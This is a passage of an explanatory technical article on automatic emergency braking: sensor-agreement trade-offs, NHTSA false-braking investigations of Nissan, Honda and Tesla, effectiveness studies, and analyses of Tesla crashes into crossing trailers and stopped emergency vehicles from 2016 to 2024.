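When both sensors must agree before the car brakes, their false-alarm rates multiply, so two rates of one in a thousand become one in a million. Their miss rates add up, because the car fails to brake if either sensor misses the obstacle. When either sensor alone can trigger braking, the miss rates multiply and the false-alarm rates add up. No one could sell a car that braked for nothing almost every day, so with sensors this imperfect, requiring agreement is the only practical rule of the four.

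In practice, radar and camera errors are correlated. A steel bridge beyond a dip in the road can return a strong radar echo and also appear in the camera image as a dark shape at the height of a car. If the camera mistakes one in a hundred of the radar's false detections for obstacles, instead of one in a thousand, false braking events rise tenfold to 1.5 a year. If the camera misses every obstacle that the radar misses, the agreement rule misses only 5 percent of obstacles instead of 6.9, but the either-sensor rule misses 2 percent instead of 0.1.

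Designers can also require a detection to persist over time. Akula and colleagues accept a radar track only after it appears in three consecutive updates, which removes most ghost echoes. This does little to filter out bridges, because their echoes persist.

Their cart used the agreement rule and braked in all 33 staged sessions with a real threat, at 20 to 30 km/h. The threats included stationary obstacles, bicycles and pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles. The cart also braked, wrongly, in all three sessions in which objects stood near it but outside its path. Three sessions are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Even a system that braked wrongly in 40 percent of such cases would do so in all three sessions about one time in 16. The 33 successes are better evidence, but they are compatible with a miss rate of several percent.

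Akula and colleagues expect a higher edge threshold to reduce these false triggers substantially. That seems doubtful for the three sessions, because the camera correctly confirmed real objects. The published braking condition covers distance, time to collision and edge share, but not how far the object is to the left or right. Agreement between two sensors shows that an object exists, but the software still has to work out whether the car will hit it.

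In the evening, street lamps and reflections added edges, and only 27 percent of the patches the camera check accepted contained an obstacle, compared with about 77 percent by day. The check also rejected a corrugated metal sheet 10.7 m away, which scored 0.3 percent. If the radar and camera must agree before the car brakes, a plain surface like that can prevent braking however strong the radar echo is.

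### Braking late

A system can also avoid false alarms by waiting longer before it intervenes. A car approaching a stationary queue at 45 mph (20 m/s) is 60 m away three seconds before a collision, and could still stop with firm but ordinary braking of 3.3 m/s². An attentive driver may not have touched the pedal yet, so the software can't distinguish that driver from one looking at a phone. At 1.25 seconds, the car is 25 m away and only hard braking at 8 m/s² will stop it in time. Almost every attentive driver has acted by then, so a system that waits this long rarely interferes with them.

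Waiting also makes it easier to predict the car's path. If the software misjudges the car's sideways acceleration by *e*, its prediction of the car's sideways position *t* seconds ahead is off by ½*et*². With an error of 0.5 m/s², the prediction is off by only 25 cm at one second but by 2.25 m at three seconds, enough to confuse one lane with the next.

The cost is a faster collision. If the brakes take hold *t* seconds before the collision, a car at speed *v* is *vt* from the obstacle and hits it at

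√(v² − 2avt)

where *a* is the braking rate. For the car at 45 mph, with braking at 8 m/s²:

| Time to collision when the brakes take hold | Error in predicted sideways position | Collision speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.25 m | none |
| 2 s | 1 m | none |
| 1.25 s | 0.4 m | none, but only just |
| 1 s | 0.25 m | 20 mph |
| 0.6 s | 0.1 m | 32 mph |

Early systems generally allowed the outcomes in the last two rows, so "mitigation" described them well. Even the collision at 32 mph has only about half the energy of one at 45 mph.

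To stop in time, a car must start braking at least *v*/2*a* before the collision, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. That is half a second at 19 mph, 1.25 seconds at 45 mph and nearly 1.9 seconds at 67 mph. At higher speeds the system therefore has to brake earlier, when the path prediction is worse and the driver may still be planning to steer around the obstacle. If it waits until one second before the collision at 67 mph, the car still hits the obstacle at about 46 mph.

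The golf cart did not need to brake early, because hard braking would stop it from 30 km/h in just over 4 m. But its published rule permits braking up to 3.5 seconds before a collision, which may have contributed to its braking for objects beside its path.

Many production systems warn the driver first, then brake lightly, and brake fully only at the end. The decision to warn is the least certain, but a mistake at that stage does the least harm because a false warning doesn't slow the car.

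### False braking on the road

Complaints to NHTSA give some idea of the harm from false braking. The agency's three largest investigations of the problem discussed here differ widely in their numbers of complaints and crashes. The first two concern AEB, and the Tesla case concerns cruise control.

| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Complaints, duplicates removed | Alleged crashes | Injury reports |
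|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, 2017–18 | 553,860 | 843 | 14 | 5 |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–22, and Accord, 2018–22 | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |

The Nissan case began with a petition from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. According to NHTSA's *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019), nobody died and the only injuries were soft-tissue injuries, such as whiplash and bruising. The television station WTHR quoted a Nissan bulletin that named "certain types of railroad crossings and metal overpasses" as triggers.

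Starting in 2018, Nissan had technicians reprogram the radar. Nissan's *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Voluntary Service Campaign* (2019) extended the work to cars that had not received the new software. The Center for Auto Safety had objected that Nissan offered its earlier remedy only during the basic warranty and treated a safety problem as a performance update.

NHTSA began investigating Honda in February 2022 and in April 2024 upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can demand a recall. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported 2,876 complaints in total. Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system's limits, but many owners told NHTSA that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had described it as normal. Both responses would be expected if the fault is rare and depends on a particular stretch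 of road.

In July 2026, Honda issued new software in what it called a product update. The first version of American Honda's *Product Update* (2026), dated 24 July, attributed "unexpected vehicle deceleration" to "software programming issues". A week later, American Honda replaced that explanation with text describing an update to "enhance driver experience" by changing when the car slows itself and by how much. The update covers CR-Vs up to 2019 and Accords up to 2020, but not the newer cars in the federal investigation.

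A second Honda case covers 295,125 Insights and Passports, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). The case page, *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, lists three alleged crashes and two alleged injuries. The investigation is pending.

Owners also sued. The Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026) reported that a federal jury rejected their contract claims in March 2026 but deadlocked on a claim under California consumer law. Honda said afterwards, in a statement carried by the Miami Herald, that the allegations "did not reflect the common real-world performance" of CMBS. Both Honda's statement and the owners' accounts can be accurate, because a fault that most drivers never experience can still affect thousands of cars in a fleet of three million.

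The Tesla case produced about 37 complaints per thousand cars, against 1.5 for Nissan and about 1 for Honda. These figures don't show how often each make braked falsely relative to the others, because they count complaints rather than events, and nearly all the Tesla complaints went to the manufacturer. The Tesla complaints also concern unexpected slowing under cruise control, which NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) distinguishes from AEB. Tesla drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and most pressed the accelerator to override the slowing.

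Some of Tesla's data aligned with its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This fits the idea that requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms, since a shadow gives no radar echo and a second sensor could have prevented the braking. But the evidence is weak because the switch also brought new software. Tesla released updates in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said this was not a finding that no defect existed.

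None of these three manufacturers' updates came with figures for misses. Raising the threshold alone will reduce complaints but also make the car less likely to brake for a real obstacle, whereas improving the detector can reduce both false alarms and misses. Complaint counts look the same in either case, so outsiders need tests with real targets to tell which change a manufacturer made.

The number of crashes is small partly because the false braking is brief. Suppose a car brakes for no reason at 8 m/s² for one second, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The gap between them shrinks by 12 m. If the false braking lasts two seconds, the gap shrinks by 24 m. At 67 mph, those distances are following gaps of 0.4 and 0.8 seconds. Most drivers leave more than 0.4 seconds but some leave less than 0.8, so releasing the brakes quickly once the evidence of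 an obstacle disappears prevents many of the crashes that a false alarm could cause.

### How many crashes AEB prevents

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS estimated the benefit in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017), using police-reported crashes in 22 states from 2010 to 2014. Because many manufacturers sold the systems as options, she could compare crash rates per insured vehicle year for cars of the same model with and without them. Warning alone reduced the rate of crashes into the vehicle ahead by 27 percent. Warning with AEB reduced it by 50 percent, and reduced the rate of such crashes with injuries by 56 percent. Volvo's City Safety was standard equipment, so she compared those cars with similar models from other makers and found a 43 percent reduction.

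The gap between 27 and 50 percent suggests that braking adds a good deal to the effect of alerting the driver. Buyers who pay extra for safety equipment may also drive more carefully, which would inflate both figures. Cicchino controlled for several influences on crash risk, but insurance records contain no direct measure of caution.

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA, published a much larger study in 2025, covering model years 2015 to 2023. AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. By then AEB was standard on many models. This weakens the objection that only cautious buyers had it, but also leaves fewer comparable cars without AEB.

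PARTS had no mileage for each car, so it used crashes in which another vehicle struck the car from behind as a measure of exposure to traffic. If cars without AEB strike another vehicle 100 times for every 100 times they are struck, and cars with AEB strike 50 times for every 100, the estimated reduction is 50 percent. The method assumes that AEB does not change how often a car is struck. If abrupt braking, whether needed or not, caused cars with AEB to be struck 110 times instead of 100, the same 50 strikes would appear as a 55 percent reduction. This bias is modest for any plausible amount of false braking. Cicchino's study avoids it by counting crashes per insured year.

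Both studies suggest that AEB prevents about half of police-reported rear-end crashes. The investigations of false braking list dozens of alleged crashes among millions of cars, so the benefit far outweighs the documented harm, even if many false-braking crashes go unreported. But about half of rear-end crashes still happen with AEB, and the average can hide weaker performance against particular vehicles, such as motorcycles.

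US carmakers made AEB nearly universal before any federal rule required it. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised IIHS and NHTSA they would fit it to at least 95 percent of their light vehicles. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds and 2026 for heavier ones up to 10,000 pounds, including large pickups and vans. IIHS announced on 2 December 2026, in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, that they had met the last target. Stellantis, the final company to do so, had fitted AEB to all its vehicles in the heavier group.

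The commitment required only modest performance. A system qualified if it reduced the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car could meet the commitment and still hit the target at 15 mph in the faster test. Many current systems do far better, and in 2024 IIHS replaced its original test with a faster one that adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. But cars built to the 2016 minimum are still on the road, so knowing that a car has AEB gives little indication of how the system will perform at highway speed.

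## 2016 to 2019: Crashes into crossing tractor-trailers

Engineers designed early AEB to prevent rear-end collisions, in which the vehicle ahead is moving the same way as the car or has stopped in its lane. A tractor-trailer crossing the road fits neither description. One Tesla in May 2016 and another in March 2019 drove under the sides of crossing trailers in Florida at about 70 mph with Autopilot engaged. Neither car gave a collision warning or braked, and both Tesla drivers died.

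### Williston, May 2016

Joshua Brown was driving a 2015 Model S east on US Highway 27A near Williston on a clear afternoon. An oncoming truck turned left across his side of the road, and the car hit the trailer at 74 mph. The lower edge of the trailer passed over the hood and sheared off the roof. The car lost so little speed that its air bags did not deploy until it struck a utility pole 8.4 seconds later.

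The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports from the car's data that Brown last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, when he raised the cruising speed. The cruise control detected no vehicle ahead for the final 95 seconds. The data did not indicate that anyone had switched off FCW or AEB. *Tesla Autopilot Crash Probe Report Released* (Mays, 2017) adds that the warning worked at speeds from 5 to 85 mph. The braking software did not differ significantly from that of a Model S that had excelled in IIHS's tests.

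The truck was also visible from far away. *Special Crash Investigations Program* (Herrera, 2018) describes how NHTSA's investigators placed a similar truck and car at the scene. The car's driver could see the top of the truck from 432 m away and all of it from 293 m, which left at least seven seconds to act. A camera behind the windshield would have had much the same view.

Tesla first said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the trailer's white side against "a brightly lit sky". Electrek published that statement with a comment from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the radar "tunes out" anything resembling an overhead sign. According to Fortune's *Tesla Is Mulling Over a Pair of Theories to Explain Autopilot Crash* (2016), Tesla told Senate staff that it was considering two possibilities. Either the camera and radar had failed to detect the trailer, or the radar had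 detected it and the software had dismissed it as a structure such as a bridge.

Little evidence supports the bright-sky explanation. The sun was high and behind the car, so it lit the trailer's side rather than shining into the camera, and a witness reported no glare. A sunlit white trailer could still have blended into the sky, but the images recovered from the car did not cover the crash, so they cannot confirm this. The NTSB found no record that the car had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object, which is consistent with both of Tesla's theories.

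The NTSB instead concluded that Tesla's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". Mobileye, which supplied the camera's image-processing chip, had already said that AEB of that generation was only for rear-end collisions. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), for which the agency asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers, found that none had designed AEB to brake for crossing vehicles in any model up to 2016.

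NHTSA also tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 against a realistic dummy vehicle. Both cars avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively when the dummy crossed their path. Because the Mercedes failed too, the crash can be explained without the Florida sky or a fault specific to Tesla.

Saying that the system was "not designed to" brake for crossing trucks does not fully explain the failure, because Tesla had added a fallback. Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system* carries a company statement that since January 2016 Autopilot could brake for anything that interrupted the camera's view of the road surface ahead, provided the radar also detected it. The NTSB describes a similar function for objects that the camera detects but cannot classify. Such a function does not need to recognise a trailer as a vehicle,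 yet it did not stop the car.

### Why a crossing trailer resembles a road sign

Radar measures only the part of an object's speed that lies along the line between the object and the sensor. For a truck crossing at a right angle at speed *u*, seen at an angle θ from the car's heading, that part is

u · sin θ

When a crossing truck is directly ahead of the car, its own motion adds nothing to the speed that radar measures along its line of sight. If the truck is crossing at 11 mph (4.9 m/s) 80 m ahead, the motion of any part within about 10 m of the car's line of travel, on either side, adds less than 0.6 m/s. That is within the margin software needs to allow for a 2 percent error in the car's own speed at 30 m/s. Almost all of a 21 m truck fits into that band, so a radar that sorts echoes by Doppler shift groups it with stationary objects such as signs and bridges.

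ACC will accept a stopped car as a target if the radar has previously tracked it moving, but this rule may not help with a crossing truck, even though the truck is moving. The smooth side of a trailer reflects radar much like a mirror, so the strongest echo comes from whichever part directly faces the sensor. That part changes as the trailer moves past, but the echo stays in the same place. If the trailer crosses the road diagonally, its side reflects most of the energy away from the car, leaving only weaker echoes from wheels, edges and fittings.

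The trailer's height also makes it harder for radar to identify. The geometry suggests that the beam passes underneath only at short range, although this is a common explanation for the crashes. If the sensor is half a metre above the road, the beam is 3 degrees tall and the trailer's lower edge is 1.1 m up, the beam still strikes the side of the trailer at 80 m. Its upper edge drops below the trailer only when the car is about 23 m away, less than a second before impact at these speeds. At longer range, a radar that doesn't measure height cannot distinguish a metal wall one to four metres above the road from a sign hanging at five.

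The camera had a different problem because its Mobileye chip, according to NHTSA, classified vehicles using a large collection of images of their rear ends. The back of a truck is a fairly compact shape with a lamp on each side and wheels beneath it, while the side of a trailer is a wide, nearly blank rectangle with open space between its widely separated wheels. NHTSA noted that an image of a trailer's side would not count as a true target in Mobileye's data.

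That open space may also explain why the fallback failed. If a camera is 1.4 m above the road and the lower edge of a trailer 50 m away is at 1.1 m, the line of sight just under that edge reaches the ground about 230 m from the car. Between the tractor's wheels and the trailer's, the camera therefore has an unbroken view of the road for 180 m beyond the trailer. Software that looks for interruptions in the road surface would find few there. Tesla has not said whether this happened at Williston.

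ACC only has to determine whether a vehicle is in the car's lane and how fast the gap is closing. For a crossing vehicle, even with perfect detection, the software must predict whether it and the car will reach the same place at the same time, and the other driver may still stop. Most vehicles on side roads do stop, and a car that braked for all of them would be undriveable. A truck at 11 mph needs only 4 m to stop with gentle braking, so until it is that close to the lane, it may be about to stop at the line.

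Researchers knew about this trade-off well before Williston. In 2011, a research project sponsored by NHTSA reported that AEB could not respond reliably in crossing tests, whatever its sensors or settings. In one test, the systems typically recognised the target "very late or not at all". The researchers did not expect AEB to gain this ability soon, partly because of the risk of more false alarms.

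### Tesla's radar-first software of September 2016

Four months after Williston, Tesla announced that radar would become a primary sensor, able to trigger braking without confirmation from the camera. Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology* reproduces the company's explanation, in which Tesla called false alarms the "big problem" in using radar to stop a car. For example, a discarded soda can with its hollow base facing the sensor can return an echo like that of a large obstacle.

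The first change was that the new software extracted six times as many objects from the same radar hardware, with more information about each. It then combined snapshots taken every tenth of a second into a three-dimensional picture and checked whether each object behaved consistently as the car moved. This helps remove stray reflections.

Overhead signs and bridges remain in every snapshot, so Tesla proposed to deal with them by location. At first, its cars would only record where they detected stationary radar objects and when they would have braked. If several cars drove safely past an object, with Autopilot on or off, Tesla would add its location to a "geocoded whitelist" of harmless places. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, cars would brake gently on radar evidence alone. The braking force would rise with the system's confidence that a collision was coming, reaching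 full strength at about 99.99 percent certainty.

Listing known bridges was a sensible way to handle the ambiguity, because the car could ignore their echoes and treat unfamiliar ones as more likely to be obstacles. A trailer across US 27A would not have been on the list, so in principle its strong, apparently stationary echo could have triggered the brakes.

However, the list does not cover newly installed signs or roads where few Teslas have driven. A listed bridge's exemption could also apply to a trailer stopped beneath it if the bridge's recorded position is too imprecise. Requiring near-certainty before full braking also delays it. At 70 mph a car travels about 3 m between snapshots, so it covers about 15 m while waiting for five more.

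Tesla also said the braking would depend on what its data showed, and gave no date for braking at full force. The announcement is therefore good evidence that Tesla understood the problem, but it does little to show that its cars could now stop for a crossing trailer.

### Delray Beach, March 2019

Before dawn on 1 March 2019, a 2018 Model 3 was heading south on US 441 in Delray Beach at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. A tractor-trailer rolled past a stop sign at a farm's driveway and began to cross in front of the car at about 11 mph. The car struck the trailer just behind its midpoint and passed underneath, losing its roof. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* puts the lower edge of the trailer at 3.6 feet (1.1 m) above the road.

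The NTSB's measurements suggest that the truck had been in the car's lane for about 3 seconds before impact. The whole combination was 68.4 feet long, including a 53-foot trailer, and about 42 feet of it had already crossed the car's line of travel when the car hit. At 11 mph (16 feet per second), those 42 feet took 2.6 seconds to cross. The truck's front had entered the 12-foot lane about 0.4 seconds before that. The Model 3 needed about 59 m to stop with hard braking at 8 m/s².

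| Position of the truck | Time before impact | Distance of the car | Outcome if the brakes take hold then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front bumper enters the car's lane | 3.0 s | 92 m | Car stops about 30 m short |
| Front bumper reaches the middle of the lane | 2.6 s | 80 m | Car stops about 20 m short |
| Front of the trailer reaches the middle of the lane | 1.6 s | 51 m | Car hits the trailer at about 26 mph |

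The estimate assumes that the truck moved at a steady speed. Security camera footage allows a rough check. It shows another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, and the truck starting to cross after that. At 11 mph, the truck would have taken about one second to cross the turn lane and bicycle lane, then spent three seconds in the Tesla's lane, which matches the footage.

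The car could therefore have stopped, but the system had only about one second after the truck entered the lane to detect it, decide to brake and build up brake pressure. If it had waited until the trailer was in front of the car, a collision would have been unavoidable. Braking would still have mattered, because guards that keep cars from sliding under trailers are typically tested at 35 mph, according to the NTSB's Williston report, and a car slowed to 26 mph would have been within the range they can handle. The Williston trailer had no side guards, which US rules did not require, and the NTSB's Delray Beach brief does not mention any.

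Tesla told the NTSB that the car's vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck as it crossed, and that the camera and radar never produced matching detections of an object. A bright sky cannot have been the reason this time, because the sun had not risen. The trailer had amber marker lights and reflective tape along its side.

The Model 3 had eight cameras, three of them facing forward, while the older car in the Williston crash had relied on one forward camera and Mobileye's chip. But Tesla told the NTSB that its AEB still required radar and camera to agree, and that it still had not designed the warning or the braking for crossing traffic or for preventing crashes at high speed.

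The first of these statements is hard to reconcile with Tesla's radar-first announcement of 2016. Tesla may never have reached the low false-alarm rate it had set as a condition, or it may not have carried the function over to the new hardware. The NTSB's brief does not establish which. Either way, a trailer that the camera tracked only intermittently could not trigger the brakes, however strong its radar echo.

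### Whether a stated limit excuses the failure

NHTSA closed its Williston investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed. It reasoned that AEB had performed as designed, that the design was in line with the rest of the industry, and that Tesla had told drivers to stay attentive.

This argument is persuasive for AEB alone, because a car whose AEB ignores crossing trucks is no more dangerous at an intersection than a car without AEB, provided the driver does not rely on it. Autopilot is different because it takes over the work that keeps a driver occupied. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of Brown's last trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

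Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, which have ramps instead of intersections. The software did not enforce this. It classed US 27A as "preferred" because the road had a central divider, and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. On an undivided road earlier in the trip, it had capped the speed at 5 mph over the limit. This distinction between divided and undivided roads did not separate roads with crossing traffic from those without it.

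US 441 was even less suited to Autopilot. The NTSB counted 34 side roads and driveways within five miles of road around the crash site, or one every 7.7 seconds at the car's speed. Tesla argued that limits on where a system can be used do not apply to Level 2 systems, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads if the driver paid attention.

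After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for. The board found the other five responses acceptable, but Tesla had not formally replied by the time of the Delray Beach report. NHTSA told the board that it had no plans to develop a way to check such restrictions. The NTSB attributed the Delray Beach crash mainly to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. It named Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot and NHTSA's inaction as contributing factors.

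It is less certain that a restriction would have saved the Delray Beach driver. He switched on Autosteer only 9.9 seconds before impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. People also look away for that long in ordinary cars. But a driver who has to steer has a strong reason to watch the road, while with Autosteer on at that speed, the car would not have given its first hands-off alert for about 25 seconds.

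NHTSA's own 2017 report weakens the idea that a written limit is enough. In it, the agency acknowledged that reasonably foreseeable misuse by owners may amount to a defect, and that manufacturers must design for inattentive drivers. It concluded that Tesla had done so. A second, very similar death two years later is evidence that the warnings did not work well enough, although two crashes are too few to show how often they failed.

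### Intersection tests since 2020

Mobileye said in 2016 that from 2018 its systems would detect vehicles turning across a car's path, and that from 2020 Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, would include this in its ratings. In the United States, NHTSA (2020) told the NTSB that it was researching further intersection tests and might later add them to its own ratings.

Cars on sale in America two years later still did badly. *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios* (2022), by the motoring organisation AAA, describes intersection tests in which a car either drove toward the side of a crossing vehicle or turned left in front of an oncoming one. AAA's *Braking Bad* (2022) lists the cars as a 2022 Chevrolet Equinox, Ford Explorer, Honda CR-V and Toyota RAV4. KBNW News reported that they crashed in every intersection run. The same cars avoided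 85 percent of rear-end collisions at 30 mph and 30 percent at 40 mph.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) then quickly got better at preventing rear-end crashes. In AAA's *Safety Progress in New AEB Technology* (2024), cars from the 2024 model year avoided every forward collision at speeds up to 35 mph, while cars from 2017 and 2018 avoided 51 percent. That result does not cover crossing traffic, which AAA returned to in 2026.

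According to Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026), four cars from the 2026 model year prevented collisions in standardised intersection scenarios. That is a big improvement on the complete failure in the 2022 test, though the two tests used different cars. But three of the four crashed when another vehicle turned into their path, which is broadly what the truck did at Williston. This is possibly because a turning vehicle changes direction as it approaches, so a prediction based on its current course is wrong until late in the turn.

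None of these results shows how a current car would respond to the side of a trailer at 70 mph. A passenger car's body reaches close to the ground, so it blocks more of the camera's view of the road than a trailer does. In IIHS's newer test, cars approach the semitrailer from behind, and the US braking standard does not require cars to brake for crossing vehicles.

Newer software has also had trouble with crossing objects. Senator Markey's office (2025) wrote to NHTSA about reports that Full Self-Driving had failed at railroad crossings, including one report that it did not detect a moving train. Like a crossing trailer, a crossing train is long and has almost no speed toward the car. Tesla had stopped using forward radar by then, so Doppler filtering cannot explain failures in cars that rely on cameras alone. The reports come from drivers and journalists and give no failure rate, but Tesla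 offers Full Self-Driving for use on ordinary streets, where it has to handle crossing traffic.

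## 2018 to 2024: Stopped vehicles and the swerving lead car

Engineers had designed early AEB for stopped vehicles in the car's own lane, though not for crossing trailers. Yet from 2018 to 2024, cars with Level 2 driver assistance repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles and stranded cars without braking. In some of these crashes, a lead vehicle hid the obstacle until it swerved away, leaving the following car only a few seconds to respond. In others, the obstacle had been in plain view for ten seconds or more.

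### Culver City, January 2018

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a 2014 Tesla Model S was following traffic in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, with Autopilot engaged. A fire truck attending an earlier crash was parked diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights on. The vehicle ahead of the Tesla steered around the truck. The Tesla sped up and hit the back of the truck, but nobody was injured. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reconstructs the last 15 seconds from the car's data.

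| Time before impact | Speed of the Tesla | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 s | 9 mph, rising to 18 mph | The car follows one vehicle at 9 to 14 m |
| 7 to 4 s | 21 mph | It follows a large SUV or pickup, and the gap shrinks from 45 m to 33 m |
| 4 to 3 s | 21 mph | The lead vehicle moves into the lane on the right |
| 3 to 0 s | 21 mph, rising to 31 mph | The car accelerates toward its set speed of 80 mph |
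| 0.49 s | about 29 mph | The system detects a stationary object and warns the driver |

If the Tesla accelerated steadily between these speeds over the last three seconds, it averaged 26 mph (11.6 m/s) and began about 35 m from the truck. A car travelling at 21 mph stops in about 6 m under hard braking (8 m/s²) and about 15 m under gentle braking (3 m/s²). The Tesla could have continued at 21 mph for another two seconds and still stopped gently. The brakes were therefore more than adequate, and the system failed either to detect the truck or to treat it as an obstacle.

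The same arithmetic shows how late the truck came into full view. Four seconds before impact, the Tesla was about 44 m from the truck and 33 m behind the lead vehicle, which was therefore only about 11 m from the truck. The lead driver had slowed to an average of roughly 12 mph before steering around the truck. The Tesla was not following too closely, since 33 m at 21 mph is a gap of 3.5 seconds.

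With no lead vehicle to follow, the cruise control then accelerated toward its set speed, as Polestar and Volvo warn that theirs will. This removed most of the remaining margin. When the system finally detected the truck, the car was less than 7 m away. Even with full braking at that instant, the car would have hit the truck at about 18 mph. If it had stayed at 21 mph, it would have had just enough room to stop.

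AEB did not activate, and the driver neither braked nor steered. He told investigators that he saw the lead vehicle change lanes but did not see the fire truck. A witness said the driver seemed to be looking down at a phone or similar device. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of the 29 minutes he used Autopilot on that trip. The software waited ten minutes before its first hands-off warning at speeds between 8 and 25 mph on a divided highway, so its checks were least frequent in slow traffic.

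### How much time a cut-out leaves

At highway speed, a cut-out leaves far less room for delay. Suppose a car travels at speed *v*, *g* seconds behind a lead vehicle at the same speed, and the lead vehicle leaves the lane *t* seconds before it would hit a stopped car. The stopped car is then about *v*(*g* + *t*) away from the car behind. Braking at a rate *a* uses *v*²/2*a* of that distance. Dividing what remains by the speed gives the time available for everything that happens before the brakes take hold:

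time left = g + t − v / 2a

At 70 mph (31.3 m/s), hard braking takes 61 m, so *v*/2*a* is just under two seconds. The table below assumes a two-second gap and also includes braking at 5 m/s², the hardest braking that Euro NCAP counts as cruise control in its tests.

| Lead vehicle leaves the lane | Distance to the stopped car | Time left before hard braking (8 m/s²) | Time left before firm ACC braking (5 m/s²) |
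|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s before it would hit | 94 m | 1.0 s | none |
| 2 s before | 125 m | 2.0 s | 0.9 s |
| 3 s before | 156 m | 3.0 s | 1.9 s |

These figures assume a dry, level road, brakes that reach full force at once and a lead vehicle that leaves the lane instantly. They also ignore the lead vehicle's length, which would add about 5 m. Real brakes take time to build up pressure, and the NTSB allows 0.2 seconds for this in a similar calculation. If the tracker needs three radar updates at 20 per second to confirm an object, that takes another 0.15 seconds. In the first row, these delays leave roughly 0.65 seconds to recognise the car and decide to brake.

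If the following gap is one second and the lead vehicle leaves the lane one second before impact, almost no time is left, and even the best possible detector could only reduce the collision speed. Acceleration also reduces the margin. If cruise control accelerates at the rate seen in Culver City for the one second available in the first row, the car hits the obstacle at about 21 mph despite full braking afterwards.

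A human driver would struggle in that case too, since many people need more than a second to react. But a driver can often see over or around the lead vehicle, notice brake lights farther ahead or leave a longer gap. The fire truck in Culver City was probably taller than the lead SUV or pickup, so part of the truck may have been visible before the lead vehicle moved aside.

### Why the software responds late

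Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Carrier Management (2019) that the cut-out is "one of the hardest scenarios". The lead vehicle blocks the camera's view, and the radar receives at most a partial echo from anything stopped beyond it. The software has no record of the obstacle moving, so it has to decide from a few new measurements whether the object in the lane is a truck or something harmless.

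While the lead vehicle is changing lanes, it occupies part of both lanes for a second or more, and the software also has to judge when to stop following it. If the software stops too early, the car could surge forward when the lead vehicle is only drifting within its lane. Stopping too late leaves the cruise control regulating its distance from a vehicle that is no longer in the way.

Tesla's AEB needed its radar and camera to agree, so it could not brake until the slower of the two had identified the obstacle. The company told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. A fire truck parked diagonally fits that description. The camera image shows a corner with parts of two sides instead of a familiar rear end, and the truck's flat panels deflect radar energy much as those of a diagonally crossing trailer do. This explanation is plausible but unproven,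 because investigators had no camera data and could not determine which sensor was late.

Tesla warned about cut-outs particularly at speeds above 50 mph, but the car in Culver City was travelling at less than half that speed when its lead vehicle left. The failure therefore didn't require high speed, although high speed makes a cut-out harder to survive.

### Emergency scenes in plain view

The Culver City crash was the earliest in a federal investigation that opened in August 2021. Krisher (2021) reported in *Tesla Autopilot hit with probe for crashing into first-responder vehicles* that NHTSA had identified 11 crashes since 2018 in which Teslas using Autopilot or cruise control hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The scenes had flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one, and the investigation covered 765,000 cars.

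NHTSA closed the case in April 2024 after reviewing many more crashes, including some away from emergency scenes. In 59 of them, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. A lead car swerving away at the last moment cannot explain crashes with that much warning. A car at 60 mph covers 134 m in five seconds and needs 45 m to stop with hard braking, which leaves more than three seconds to detect the hazard.

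NHTSA's figures on what an attentive driver could have seen are strong evidence that many drivers were not watching. They are weaker evidence about the sensors, because a person can recognise a row of flashing lights long before software can place a vehicle in the correct lane. But a camera behind the windshield has much the same view as the driver, so something other than a blocked view must have kept these cars from braking in time.

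### Two Ford crashes in 2024

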